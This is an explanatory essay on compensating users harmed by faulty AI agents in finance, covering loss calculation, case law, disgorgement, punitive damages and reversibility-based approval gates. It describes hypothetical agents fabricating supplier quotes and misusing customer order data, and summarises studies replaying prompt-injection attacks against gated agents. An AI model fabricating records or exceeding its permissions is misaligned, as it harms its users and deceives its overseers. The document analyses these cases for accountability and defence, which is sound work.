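Between late 2021 and August 2023, an employee of the hedge fund firm Two Sigma changed the settings of more than a dozen trading models without permission. The SEC found in a January 2025 order that some of the firm's funds and client accounts earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

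A deployer whose faulty agent runs many accounts should calculate the loss for each user separately, because users who lost money have no share in other users' gains. The changes at Two Sigma made its clients $235 million overall but lost money for some of them. If the firm had added all its clients' results together, it could have said that it owed nothing.

### Market falls the deployer did not cause

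An index removes the effect of a market fall only if the user would have been in the market anyway. Suppose an agent tells a user that a fund charges 0.2% a year when it charges 1%. The user invests $10,000, which they would have kept out of the market had they known the true fee, and the market falls by 30%. Without the false statement, the user would still have the $3,000 they lost, but the fall had nothing to do with the fee.

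English negligence law limits such claims to the kinds of loss the defendant's duty was meant to protect against. The leading case is *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), usually called SAAMCO. Valuers had carelessly overvalued properties, lenders had relied on the valuations, and prices had then collapsed. In one of the three appeals, a lender advanced £1.75 million on a building valued at £2.5 million but worth about £1.8 million, and lost about £1.3 million. The House of Lords limited the damages to the amount of the overvaluation, about £700,000.

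Lord Hoffmann explained the rule with the example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly tells him it is fit, so he goes on an expedition and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with the knee. He wouldn't have gone if the doctor had been careful, but the doctor is not liable. Under this rule, the user in the fund example can recover the extra fee of about $80 a year, but not the $3,000.

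The outcome changes if the instruction was meant to keep the money out of the market. If a user tells an agent to keep $10,000 in cash for a house deposit and the agent buys the same fund instead, the user should recover the $3,000.

*Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021) shows why the purpose of the advice matters more than whether the market moved. The society sold fixed-rate mortgages and used contracts called interest-rate swaps to protect itself against changes in rates. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised that it could use an accounting method that kept swings in the swaps' value from affecting its reported capital. When the error came to light in 2013, the society no longer had enough capital to keep the swaps, so it closed them early at a cost of £32.7 million.

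The lower courts refused to make the auditor pay for this loss, which had come from a fall in interest rates, but the UK Supreme Court held the auditor liable. The society had wanted the advice to know whether it had enough capital to hold the swaps, so having to close them was the risk the advice concerned. The court halved the damages, to about £13.4 million, because the society had been careless in taking on too many swaps.

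The exchange Binance made a similar distinction after the cryptocurrency crash of October 10, 2025, though by company policy, not court order. Many customers had borrowed against tokens they held there. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reported that one of these tokens, the stablecoin USDe, fell to 65 cents on Binance before recovering. Binance automatically liquidated the positions of customers whose tokens no longer covered their debts.

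The Block's *Binance to compensate some users after several markets depeg* (2025) reports that Binance would pay customers who had used any of three tokens as collateral and were hurt by the price collapse between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC. Each would receive the difference between the price at midnight and the price at which the exchange had liquidated them. If Binance had sold a customer's 10,000 USDe at 70 cents and the midnight price was a dollar, the customer would get $3,000.

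The time window was meant to separate losses caused by the platform's faults from losses caused by the crash. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance put the market's low point at 21:20 to 21:21, about 15 minutes before the three tokens fell sharply. It paid about $283 million for losses it linked to its own faults and refused to cover market losses or unrealised profits. It let people who had bought the tokens cheaply keep their gains.

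Two days later, Binance (2025) offered another $300 million, in payments of $4 to $6,000, to customers who had lost at least 30% of their portfolios in forced liquidations. It described this as support and denied responsibility for the market's fall. Keeping the two funds separate was sensible, because only money that is owed has to match the loss. But Binance itself decided which losses it owed compensation for, and critics blamed it for much of the crash, an accusation that its founder called far-fetched in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). A deployer that wants users to trust a similar decision should let someone independent check the times and prices.

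### Benefits, avoidable losses, interest and tax

A benefit reduces the claim only if the error caused that benefit. In *The New Flamenco* (2017), a company that had hired a cruise ship returned it two years early, and the owners sold it for about $23.8 million. By the time the hire should have ended, after the 2008 financial crisis, the ship was worth $7 million. The company argued that it had saved the owners far more than the €7.6 million they were claiming in lost income. The UK Supreme Court rejected this because the owners could have sold the ship at any time, and selling it was their own commercial decision. If an agent wrongly cancels a user's rental contract and the user then decides to sell the property at a good price, that profit does not reduce the user's claim.

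Casebriefs' *Nesbit v. McNeil* summarises a 1990 appeal decision on churning, in which the account's gains could not be deducted from the broker's liability for excess commissions. This is easy to justify if the client would have made the gains anyway. But if the excessive trades produced the gains, refusing the deduction leaves the client better off than proper trading would have. That is harder to defend as compensation, though it stops a broker from charging for unnecessary trades.

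Courts normally deduct money the victim received from someone else who shares responsibility for the loss, but only its net value. Rolf had settled with other defendants for $175,000 and given them his Delanair shares as part of the deal. The appeals court told the trial judge to subtract the value of those shares from the $175,000 before crediting the settlement against Rolf's claim. Courts generally don't deduct gifts, such as money a friend gave the victim out of sympathy.

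A defendant that says the user could have avoided part of the loss usually has to prove it, and the user may have had a good reason not to act. In a case before the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a customer named Ahlstedt said he had not gone back into the market because he feared the firm would wrongly close his positions again. An official had dismissed his claim because he had not limited his loss, but the commission sent it back for a hearing. A user who no longer trusts an agent could give the same reason for not letting it buy the shares back, though the argument would be weaker if they could easily have bought the shares themselves.

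Interest compensates for the time the user went without the money. The trial judge in *Rolf* refused interest on the main award, partly because the broker was not the main wrongdoer. The Second Circuit reversed this and ordered 7% a year from January 1971, because Rolf had been without his money for nine years and high inflation had reduced its value. English courts usually award simple interest, but a claimant who proves they lost compound interest can recover it. On $10,000 at 7% over ten years, simple interest is $7,000 and compound interest is about $9,670.

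The tax loss from a wrongful sale is easy to overstate, because buying the shares back reduces later tax. Suppose an agent wrongly sells 100 shares for $50 each that the user bought for $20 each. At a 15% rate, the user owes $450 in tax on the gain. If they buy the shares back at $50, that price becomes their new cost for tax purposes, so they will owe $450 less when they sell again. If they would otherwise have sold in five years, their loss is the cost of paying $450 five years early, which is about $97 at 5% interest. The loss is larger if the early sale led to a higher tax rate, or if the user would never have sold. The compensation may also be taxable, in which case the deployer has to pay more so that the user is left with the right amount after tax.

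### When the agent had several proper choices

C is often the hardest term in the formula to calculate. An instruction like "put $10,000 into a technology fund" has many proper outcomes, unlike "keep these shares", which has only one. The randomness in an AI agent's choices makes C harder still to calculate. The deployer can restore the conditions before the error and rerun the agent, but each rerun shows only one thing the agent might have done.

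Suppose the agent ignored the instruction and bought a memecoin now worth $6,000. The deployer reruns it many times, and the proper runs choose among three funds:

| Fund chosen | Share of proper reruns | Value now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | $10,800 | $4,800 |
| Q | 30% | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| R | 10% | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Average | | $10,380 | $4,380 |

A single rerun would make the user's compensation depend on luck, because the calculated loss could be $4,800, $4,000 or $3,000. A deployer could also cheat by rerunning the agent until it chose R, and a user with access to the same agent could do so until it chose P. Always using the most common choice avoids this, but treats a 60% chance as a certainty.

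The average removes the luck, and it is cheap to estimate. The results here vary by about $580 around their average, so 100 reruns would normally put the estimate within about $115 of the true figure. But it can include things that it shouldn't:

- Some reruns may repeat the original error. If 5% of them bought the memecoin again, including them would cut the loss by $219. The user was entitled to a proper purchase, so the deployer should exclude these runs.
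- Some may use later information. A newer model, or one with access to today's web, may know that P went up. The rerun needs the original model, settings, prices and news.
- Some may choose a fund that the user would have rejected when asked to approve it.

Whoever sorts the reruns should judge each one by what the agent did, without seeing how the investment performed. Otherwise a deployer might exclude reruns in which the agent chose P, claiming the choice was too risky, and a user might exclude those in which it chose R, claiming the choice was careless.

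In general, later prices should be used to value an investment, but not to decide which investment the user or agent would have made. Later events can still matter when they would have changed the outcome whatever anyone chose. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a company ended a ship hire four years early. The Iraq war later broke out, which would have allowed the company to cancel anyway. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, awarded damages only up to the start of the war. Similarly, if fund Q closed and returned everyone's money a month after the error, the calculation should not assume that the user would have stayed in it.

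English law has no settled rule for an agent's hypothetical choice. When a claim depends on what the claimant would have done, courts decide what was more likely than not and treat it as certain, but when it depends on an independent third party's choice, they can award a percentage of the loss that matches the chance. The average resembles the second approach. In contract cases, courts often base damages on the cheapest way the defendant could have performed, which here would be R. But in *Durham Tees Valley Airport v bmibaby* (2010), where an airline had promised to run flights from an airport without saying how many, the Court of Appeal told the trial judge to assess how the airline would actually have operated. An agent with one task and some freedom in how to do it is closer to that case.

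The average over proper reruns is therefore a good default when the agent had a real choice, but better evidence should replace it. If the log shows that the agent had already picked Q before a fault sent the money elsewhere, the loss is $4,000 and no reruns are needed. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, reruns may be impossible, and an index of technology funds is probably the best remaining estimate.

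## Profits from the error, and misconduct

Sometimes an agent's error makes money. In the fund example, when A fell to $70, the wrong trade made the user $1,000 better off than if the agent had left the account alone. The deployer owes no compensation, but there is still the question of who keeps the $1,000.

### Who keeps an accidental gain

Investment advisers usually let the client keep the gain from a trading error and bear any loss themselves. In the United States, the duty to bear the loss rests on a 1988 letter from the SEC's staff. *Dealing with Investment Errors* (Helm and Johnson, 2013) explains that some advisers had been asking brokers to absorb the loss from a mistaken trade, promising to send them enough commissions to make up for it. Clients pay the commissions, so they would have paid for the adviser's mistake. The staff answered that an adviser who makes an error in placing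 a trade must bear the cost of correcting it.

Helm and Johnson, who were partners at the law firm Dechert, read this letter narrowly. If the contract makes the adviser liable only for gross negligence, the client may have to bear the loss from an ordinary slip. SEC staff look at the circumstances, including what the adviser told the client, before deciding whether such a clause is misleading.

Firms' policies on gains vary more. *Trade Error Procedures* (2019), a model policy for investment firms, credits any gain to the account where the error happened. But the brokerage Edward Jones tells customers in *Trade corrections* that it will absorb any loss from an error and keep any gain. According to Law Insider's *Error Correction*, the brokerage LPL also covers losses from its own errors, and may remove a gain from the client's account and benefit from it.

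A deployer should let the user keep the $1,000 unless the contract clearly says otherwise. There is a case for having the firm keep both the gains and the losses from its errors, since this puts the client in exactly the position they would have been in without the error, which is all that compensation is meant to do. But the client's money was at risk until someone noticed, and the firm has a reason to discover errors mainly in trades that went well. Trust law also generally requires a trustee to hand over any profit made from the trust's property unless the beneficiaries agreed otherwise.

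The same reasoning determines who owns a profit in an error account. Suppose the agent bought 900 unwanted shares at £50 and the price is £52 when the deployer finds out. The £1,800 gain belongs to the user, so the deployer should pay £52 a share to take them over. If the price then rises to £55, the deployer can keep the extra £2,700, because it would have borne the loss if the price had fallen.

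### Using one user's gain to cover another's loss

Suppose a fault makes an agent place wrong trades in two accounts. Carla gains $5,000 and Dev loses $3,000. As with Two Sigma's clients, the overall gain does not reduce Dev's loss.

The deployer might therefore take $3,000 from Carla's gain and give it to Dev, but this would make Carla pay the deployer's debt. She did nothing to Dev. Her gain came from a risk that the deployer took with her savings, and if her trade had lost money, nobody would have asked Dev to help cover the loss. Taking the $3,000 is still harder to criticise than paying Dev nothing, because he gets his money back and Carla is still $2,000 better off than if the fault had never happened.

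Offsetting gains and losses within one person's account, or netting, is sometimes fair. *Trade Error Procedures* allows it only when the trades form a single transaction. American trust law is a little more flexible. Helm and Johnson describe a general presumption against netting, except when the gain and the loss come from a single breach. A court considers whether the trades followed from one decision or strategy, how much time separated them, whether the trustee already knew about the earlier ones, and whether the trustee meant to break the rules. A Missouri appeals court allowed netting for five improper investments a bank made at the same time, but not for seven it made over seven years.

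If one wrong setting causes 40 mistaken trades in a user's account in an afternoon, the deployer can reasonably set $900 of gains against $1,500 of losses and pay $600. If the deployer learns of the fault that evening and leaves the agent running, it shouldn't use the next day's gains to reduce what it owes for the first day. Gains from trades the agent made properly don't reduce what the deployer owes, because they already belonged to the user.

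### Whether this makes errors too expensive

A deployer can object that these rules charge it more than the harm it does. Carla and Dev are $2,000 better off between them, yet the deployer pays $3,000. Or suppose an error is equally likely to gain or lose a user $1,000. Users lose nothing on average, but the deployer pays an average of $500 per error. It would therefore spend up to $500 to prevent an error that costs users nothing on average, and pass that expense on to them.

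But full netting would leave the deployer with almost no reason to prevent errors. Over a hundred such errors, it would expect to pay nothing, even though about fifty users would each have lost $1,000 on a gamble they never agreed to. The deployer is also the only one who can test the agent, limit its trades or switch it off. And gains and losses from real errors don't balance out, because every mistaken trade incurs fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

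Some overpayment remains, but it is usually small. If one trade in 10,000 goes wrong this way, paying every loser and letting every winner keep the gain costs the deployer five cents a trade. That seems worth paying to avoid arguing about which good results were really errors.

### Disgorgement

The gains discussed so far went to users. When the deployer profits by breaking a rule, compensation may not take away that profit, because it is based on the harmed party's loss. The alternative is disgorgement, which is based on what the wrongdoer gained.

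Courts have long ordered people to give up profits from wrongs that cost the victim nothing. In a Washington case from 1946, a company used another person's egg-washing machine without permission while the owner had no use for it. The court made the company pay its profits to the owner. In a Kentucky case from 1936, a man charged tourists to visit a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't get into the cave from his own property, but the court awarded him a third of the profits.

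Honesty matters for profits in a way that it doesn't for compensation. The coal company in *Livingstone* mined another man's coal by mistake and paid roughly what permission would have cost, not its profit. Similarly, under American restitution law, someone who knowingly violates another person's rights must generally give up the net profit, while someone who does so innocently usually owes only the value of what they took. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and many investment advisers, must give up the profit even if they didn't know they were doing wrong.

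### Sripetch and the limits on disgorgement

In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), decided on June 4, the US Supreme Court settled whether the SEC must prove that investors lost money before a court can order disgorgement. Ongkaruck Sripetch ran frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some, he and his partners acquired shares, promoted the company until the price rose, and then sold. He agreed that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he objected that it had no evidence that investors had lost money. Newsday (2026) reported that he was fighting an order to repay more than $3 million, including interest.

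The trial judge thought the SEC had shown a loss. The appeals court held that the SEC didn't need to show one, which deepened a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeals court. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a victim is someone whose legally protected interests the defendant has violated, whether or not that person is poorer as a result.

Sripetch argued that disgorgement should restore the status quo, and that taking his money to give to people who had lost none would not restore it. Gorsuch answered that when a wrong enriches one person without causing another a loss, no order can return both to where they started. A court can either take the wrongdoer's gain or let him keep it, and courts of equity have traditionally taken it.

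The ruling left in place two limits from an earlier case, *Liu v. SEC* (2020):

- The SEC can take only the net profit from the violation, after expenses, and not everything the wrongdoer received.
- The money must go to the wronged investors. *Liu* rejected the SEC's habit of paying it to the Treasury.

Campbell, Nowak and Helms, in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, stress that much remains unresolved. Shortly after *Liu*, Congress expressly added disgorgement to the SEC's powers, and the SEC argues that under the new provision it no longer has to connect the profits to particular victims. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that is right, what happens when paying investors is impractical, or whether the SEC can seek disgorgement for a violation that invades no investor's rights.

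The defendant's right to a jury is also unsettled. Justice Thomas, writing only for himself, argued that Congress has turned disgorgement into an ordinary legal remedy, which requires a jury. He noted that the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion of disgorgement in 2024 but returned only $345 million to victims. The SEC replied that it had collected less than it was awarded, and suggested that 88% of what it collects is designated for distribution.

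### When an agent breaks a rule and no customer loses

Suppose an investment service promises its customers that it will use their orders only to carry them out. Its agent also uses them to work out which funds are about to become popular, and trades on this with the service's own money. The customers get the same prices as before. The service makes $50,000 in a month when it would otherwise have made $20,000, and pays $3,000 in extra trading fees.

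Compensation is zero, because no customer lost anything. The net profit from breaking the promise is $50,000 − $20,000 − $3,000, or $27,000. If the service owed its customers a fiduciary duty, they would have a good claim to that sum even if nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing. They could divide it according to how much the agent made from each customer's orders or, if the logs don't show this, according to the size of the orders.

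An ordinary shop whose agent did something similar would have a better defence, because it could say that no human there knowingly did wrong. This defence raises the same problem as the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*.

*Sripetch* helps only where someone's rights are at stake. If the agent had instead made $27,000 by exceeding an exchange's position limit, it would be hard to name a customer whose rights it had violated. A fine from the exchange or a regulator would fit that case better. *Sripetch* also concerns claims by the SEC under securities law, so customers who bring their own suits need a separate legal basis.

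Disgorgement alone doesn't make such conduct unprofitable. If there is a one in three chance that anyone will discover the trading, the service will, on average, give back $9,000 and keep $18,000.

### Whether misconduct should cost more than error

A user who loses $2,000 needs $2,000 to recover, whether the agent misread a number or deceived someone. Any extra payment for misconduct therefore needs a reason other than repair. Courts usually justify it as a way to punish the wrongdoer and deter others.

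American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation when a defendant acted maliciously or with reckless disregard for others' rights. Neither carelessness nor a breach of contract is enough by itself. English courts are stricter, and since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964) they have mostly reserved such awards for officials who abuse their power and for defendants who calculated that the wrong would earn them more than they would have to pay.

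States differ on when an employer or other principal owes punitive damages for what an agent did. Some hold the employer liable whenever an employee was acting within the job. Others follow the American Law Institute's second restatement of torts, which requires one of four things:

- The principal authorised the act and the way the agent carried it out.
- The agent was unfit, and the principal was reckless in employing or keeping it.
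- The agent was a manager acting within the scope of the job.
- The principal, or one of its managers, later approved the act.

These rules assume a human agent who can act with malice. For software, the second and fourth grounds are the most useful, because they depend on what people at the deployer knew and did. A deployer that ignores several reports of its agent inventing invoices looks reckless. The third ground is less predictable, because a court may hesitate to call an AI agent a manager even when it has a manager's powers, such as running a company's whole purchasing budget.

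The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell took a different approach in *Punitive Damages* (1998). They argued that the payment should make up for the times when the injurer escapes liability:

total payment = harm ÷ probability of being held liable

If an agent causes $2,000 of harm and claimants succeed one time in four, total damages should be $8,000, of which $2,000 is compensation and $6,000 is punitive. The deployer then pays $8,000 once for every four incidents, which equals the harm they cause and gives it the right incentive to prevent them. Lower damages would make carelessness profitable, and higher damages could discourage useful services.

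On this theory, how badly someone behaved matters only if it affects their chance of escaping liability. The extra payment should be large for a small, hidden loss and zero for an obvious disaster like Knight Capital's, where everyone could see who had caused it. In an order against Betterment, an automated investment adviser, the SEC found that coding errors and undisclosed changes to a tax-saving service had cost clients about $4 million. The loss was spread over more than 25,000 accounts, averaging less than $160 each. Few clients would notice a loss that small or sue over it.

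The formula is very sensitive to the probability that a claimant succeeds, which is hard to estimate. If claimants succeed one time in 20, the same $2,000 of harm implies a payment of $40,000 in total, with punitive damages 19 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, although it had accepted in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

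### An agent whose intent is unclear

Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent must get quotes from three suppliers before each order. It contacts one, invents the other two quotes, and the firm overpays by $2,000. The log is consistent with two explanations. A connection may have failed, and the model filled the gap with plausible numbers. Or its training may have rewarded completed forms, so it produces false quotes whenever real ones take too long.

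Punitive damages would probably be zero if nobody at the deployer had any warning, and could be substantial if the deployer had ignored complaints. The court can base this decision on what the humans knew, without deciding what the agent "intended". The weakness of this test is that a deployer can avoid learning about problems by not looking for them.

The multiplier depends only on how often false quotes lead to a successful claim, not on intent. If one false quote in four does, the deployer pays $8,000 even if the cause was an innocent fault. Many people will find that unfair, since a punitive award normally implies blame.

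With good records, a deployer can find and repay the victims who haven't claimed, instead of paying a multiplier on the claims it receives. Suppose it checks every past order and finds 40 firms that each overpaid by $2,000, only 10 of which had claimed. A multiplier of four would charge the deployer $8,000 per claim, or $80,000 in total. Repaying all 40 firms would also take $80,000, and the money would go to the firms that are owed it. The multiplier is a substitute for finding the other victims, so a deployer that finds and repays them shouldn't have to pay it as well. A deployer that could have checked and chose not to has a much weaker case against paying extra.

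### Repair that is not money

Harmed users also need to know what happened to check the deployer's calculation, correct their tax returns and decide whether to keep using the agent. The SEC found that in January 2016 Betterment went from scanning accounts for tax savings daily to every other day, but still described the scans as daily in some materials until April 2019. A useful notice includes the dates, the effect on that user's account, the method of calculation and a way to object. Users who gained should get one too, since they may owe tax on the gain.

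False records can do harm long after the money has been returned. If an agent's mistake makes a user miss a loan payment, the lender may report it, and the user may pay more for a mortgage two years later. The deployer should ask the lender to correct the report and give the user a letter explaining the error. It should also correct the agent's stored notes, because an agent that has recorded a wrong account number as "confirmed" may well send money to it again.

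The wording of an apology can affect whether people accept a settlement. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the law professor Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to settle. 52% said they would accept the offer with no apology, 73% when the cyclist took responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. Companies often avoid apologising because they fear admitting liability, though in England and Wales the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The apology should come from a person with the authority to change something, because one generated by the agent, like the PocketOS confession, does not commit anyone to anything.

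### Showing that a fix worked

The last part of non-monetary repair is fixing or withdrawing the agent. Withdrawal is better when nobody can find the cause of the error, or when another error would cost more than the deployer could pay.

A deployer that claims to have fixed the agent should first reproduce the error with the old version under the original conditions. If it can't, a clean result from the new version is weak evidence of a fix. It should then run the new version enough times that the error would probably appear if it remained. If the old version made the error in 2% of runs, a fix that did nothing would still have a 13% chance of producing no errors in 100 runs, but only about a 0.2% chance in 300. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent runs without an error, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

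The tests should include situations the engineers did not use when designing the fix, such as other currencies, recipients and wordings. They should also include ordinary tasks, because an agent could avoid paying the wrong person by refusing every payment. The error count should come from bank or broker records, not from the agent's own reports.

When errors are rare, a period without one is weak evidence that the repair worked. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a month and used to send one in 10,000 to the wrong person, it would take 30 months without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen at all. A deployer can't ask users to wait that long, so it needs a separate check that blocks wrong payments even when the agent attempts them, and it can test that check in an afternoon.

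## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

A person can't check everything an agent does, so a deployer has to decide in advance which actions the agent should pause for a person to check. One useful guide is how hard an action would be to reverse.

### Permission to act and ability to undo

Access controls determine what an agent may do, not whether its actions can be undone. For example, a bookkeeping agent with permission to pay a firm's suppliers might pay one by card, with a right to a refund, and another by sending stablecoins to a wallet address. The same permission covers both payments, but a mistake in the second may be permanent. An unauthorized action can also be easy to undo. If an agent renames a folder without permission, anyone can change the name back in seconds.

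IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, treats reversibility as a separate risk factor from the range of actions an agent can take. It points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a contract or sale does. A firm can delete its copy of an order, but the seller still expects payment.

The framework recommends human approval for irreversible actions and gives making payments as an example. This advice is sensible but too broad for an agent that makes payments all day, because some payments are much easier to recover than others.

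### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a finer scale with five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Someone can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
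| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class includes changes to access and passwords | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The class only stops the agent from deciding by itself.

Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

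1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the action.
2. Whoever would undo the action already has the power to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A payment to a stranger meets only the first condition. The bank statement records the old balance exactly, but it doesn't let the user restore that balance, and the stranger already has the money.

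R2 covers compensation, which doesn't quite restore the old state but leaves a difference small enough to accept. If an agent books a $200 hotel room with a $15 cancellation fee, cancelling is a compensating action that leaves the user $15 poorer. An action belongs in R2 only if the deployer knows that the total cost has a limit, so a refund button alone isn't enough.

An action with several effects gets the highest class of any of its effects. Saving an invoice might be R1, but saving it and emailing it to a customer is R4, because the disclosure can't be undone. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise is also classed as R4 unless the deployer trusts the toolmaker's description of it. A deployer can lower an action's class if it records a reason, unless the action discloses information to outsiders.

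The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. A payment tool might have a preview setting that calculates a fee without sending money, and a rule could put that use in R0. Such a rule should describe the safe use exactly rather than just check that dangerous words are absent, because a database command that appears only to read data can sometimes change it.

### Five financial actions

Waghmare and Sufi don't give classes for the five actions below. The table applies their definitions, and other people could reasonably choose differently.

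| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a balance | R0 | Nothing changes |
| Drafting an order in the user's account, without sending it | R1 | The user can delete the draft, and no outsider has seen it. If it replaced an earlier draft, the agent must have saved that one |
| Placing an order that the user can cancel | R2 while it can't be filled, otherwise R3 | Cancelling is cheap before the trade happens, but afterwards the cost depends on the price |
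| Sending a refundable card payment | R2 if the refund is automatic, otherwise R3 | The merchant has the money, and may have to agree to return it |
| Sending cryptocurrency to a stranger | R4 | Only the recipient can send it back |

A limit order can be cancelled only until it is filled, so the time the user has to cancel depends on when the agent places it. Suppose an agent offers to buy 100 shares at £48 when the price is £50. If it places the order overnight, the user can cancel it before the market opens. If it places the order during trading hours, the order may fill within a minute, and the shares might be worth £45 by the time anyone notices. A deployer that wants to treat these orders as R2 could have the agent place them only when the market is closed and tell the user at once.

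How easily a card payment can be undone depends on whose agent made the mistake. A shop's agent can refund a customer it has overcharged, because the shop can send money back. A customer's agent usually has to ask the shop for a refund, so the same mistake is harder to undo.

Under the suggested policy, Lobstar Wilde would have needed Pash's approval before giving away its tokens. But it would also have needed approval to send the few hundred dollars the stranger asked for, because an action's class doesn't depend on the amount.

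### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They drafted the labels with AI help:

| Class | Share of the registry | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62.1% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 5.8% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3.4% | 18 |
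| Hard to recover (R3) | 7.3% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21.5% | 115 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that do more, 115 are in R4, and only 49 are in the two classes whose actions are fairly easy to undo.

MCP already lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or interacting with the outside world. The researchers converted these annotations into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with their own labels, and 118 differed. For 20 tools, the annotations would have let the agent act without asking where the registry required approval. Ten of those were tools that the registry put in R4 and the toolmaker had marked as read-only. For another 41 tools, the annotations were stricter than the registry. All 13 R2 tools in the comparison were bound to differ because no combination of annotations means "compensable".

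The registry's labels aren't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The other two were payment tools, one of which converts currency, and there wasn't enough evidence about how they worked to rate them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

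The 51% match rate makes the registry look worse than it probably is, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives about 74%. But the reviewer moved 30 of the 31 R1 labels to a higher class. The reasons for disagreement included whether an outsider might have seen the change and who had the power to reverse it, which are the second and third conditions for exact restoration. A deployer should therefore be most suspicious of labels that mark an action as fully restorable.

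### What replaying recorded runs can show

Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval gate based on the classes to 2,158 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tests. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent would read. The researchers compared several gates, including a simple one that asks for approval before any action that changes something.

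Their main gate also tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data to an outsider becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple gate would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple gate 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each.

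All 11 extra cases came from tests in a workplace chat program, and all depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That is reasonable, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. But when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their gate also caught only 18. In the banking tests, both gates caught all six attacks and asked for approval equally often. Six attacks are too few to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think the more elaborate gate is better at stopping bad payments.

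A replay compares gates fairly because each one is tested on the same actions, but it can't show what would have happened after a pause. The user might have approved the attacker's payment, or the agent might have tried another route after a refusal, so the 29 pauses can't be counted as 29 prevented losses. Later approval requests in the same run might also never have arisen.

### POLAR: looking for a way back first

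A fixed label can't take account of the current situation. A booking may be refundable today and not tomorrow. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a gate that looks for a way to undo each action just before the agent takes it. The gate uses two sets of facts. One is a handwritten list of what can undo each tool's effects and at what loss. The other is the current state of the database, which the software rebuilds at every turn. The gate then works as follows:

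1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. Starting with the last action, the gate searches the list for a step that would undo each one, and checks any conditions against the current state.
3. It gives each undoing step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores the list author's confidence in it. A step that only compensates scores that confidence × (1 − the loss).
4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step.
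5. If the score is below 0.80, or if the gate finds no complete sequence, it blocks the action.

Suppose a flight change has a compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%. The change scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent can proceed. With a loss of 20%, it would score 0.76 and the gate would block it. Sending an email scores zero, so the gate blocks any plan that includes one.

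The researchers tried the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. In the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

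The list treated returns and exchanges of delivered goods as irreversible, so the gate blocked them, which plausibly explains the shop results. It blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges by gpt-oss-120B alone. Customers often have good reason to ask for these. A return undoes a purchase, so a gate that blocks returns can prevent the repair it is supposed to protect.

It is also unclear whether the search caused the gains in the airline tasks. When the researchers allowed only exact inverses, the gate blocked nearly every change because the airline list had none. The score still rose by 0.087 with the model they tested, compared with 0.080 with the full search. Weak agents may do better when something stops them from changing bookings. The gate also never carried out the steps it found, so the study doesn't show that they would have worked.

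Waghmare and Sufi suggest that a deployer could combine the two methods, though nobody has tested this. For payments, if the search fails, the system should probably ask the user instead of refusing. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but had no reliable results for it.

### When users stop reading the requests

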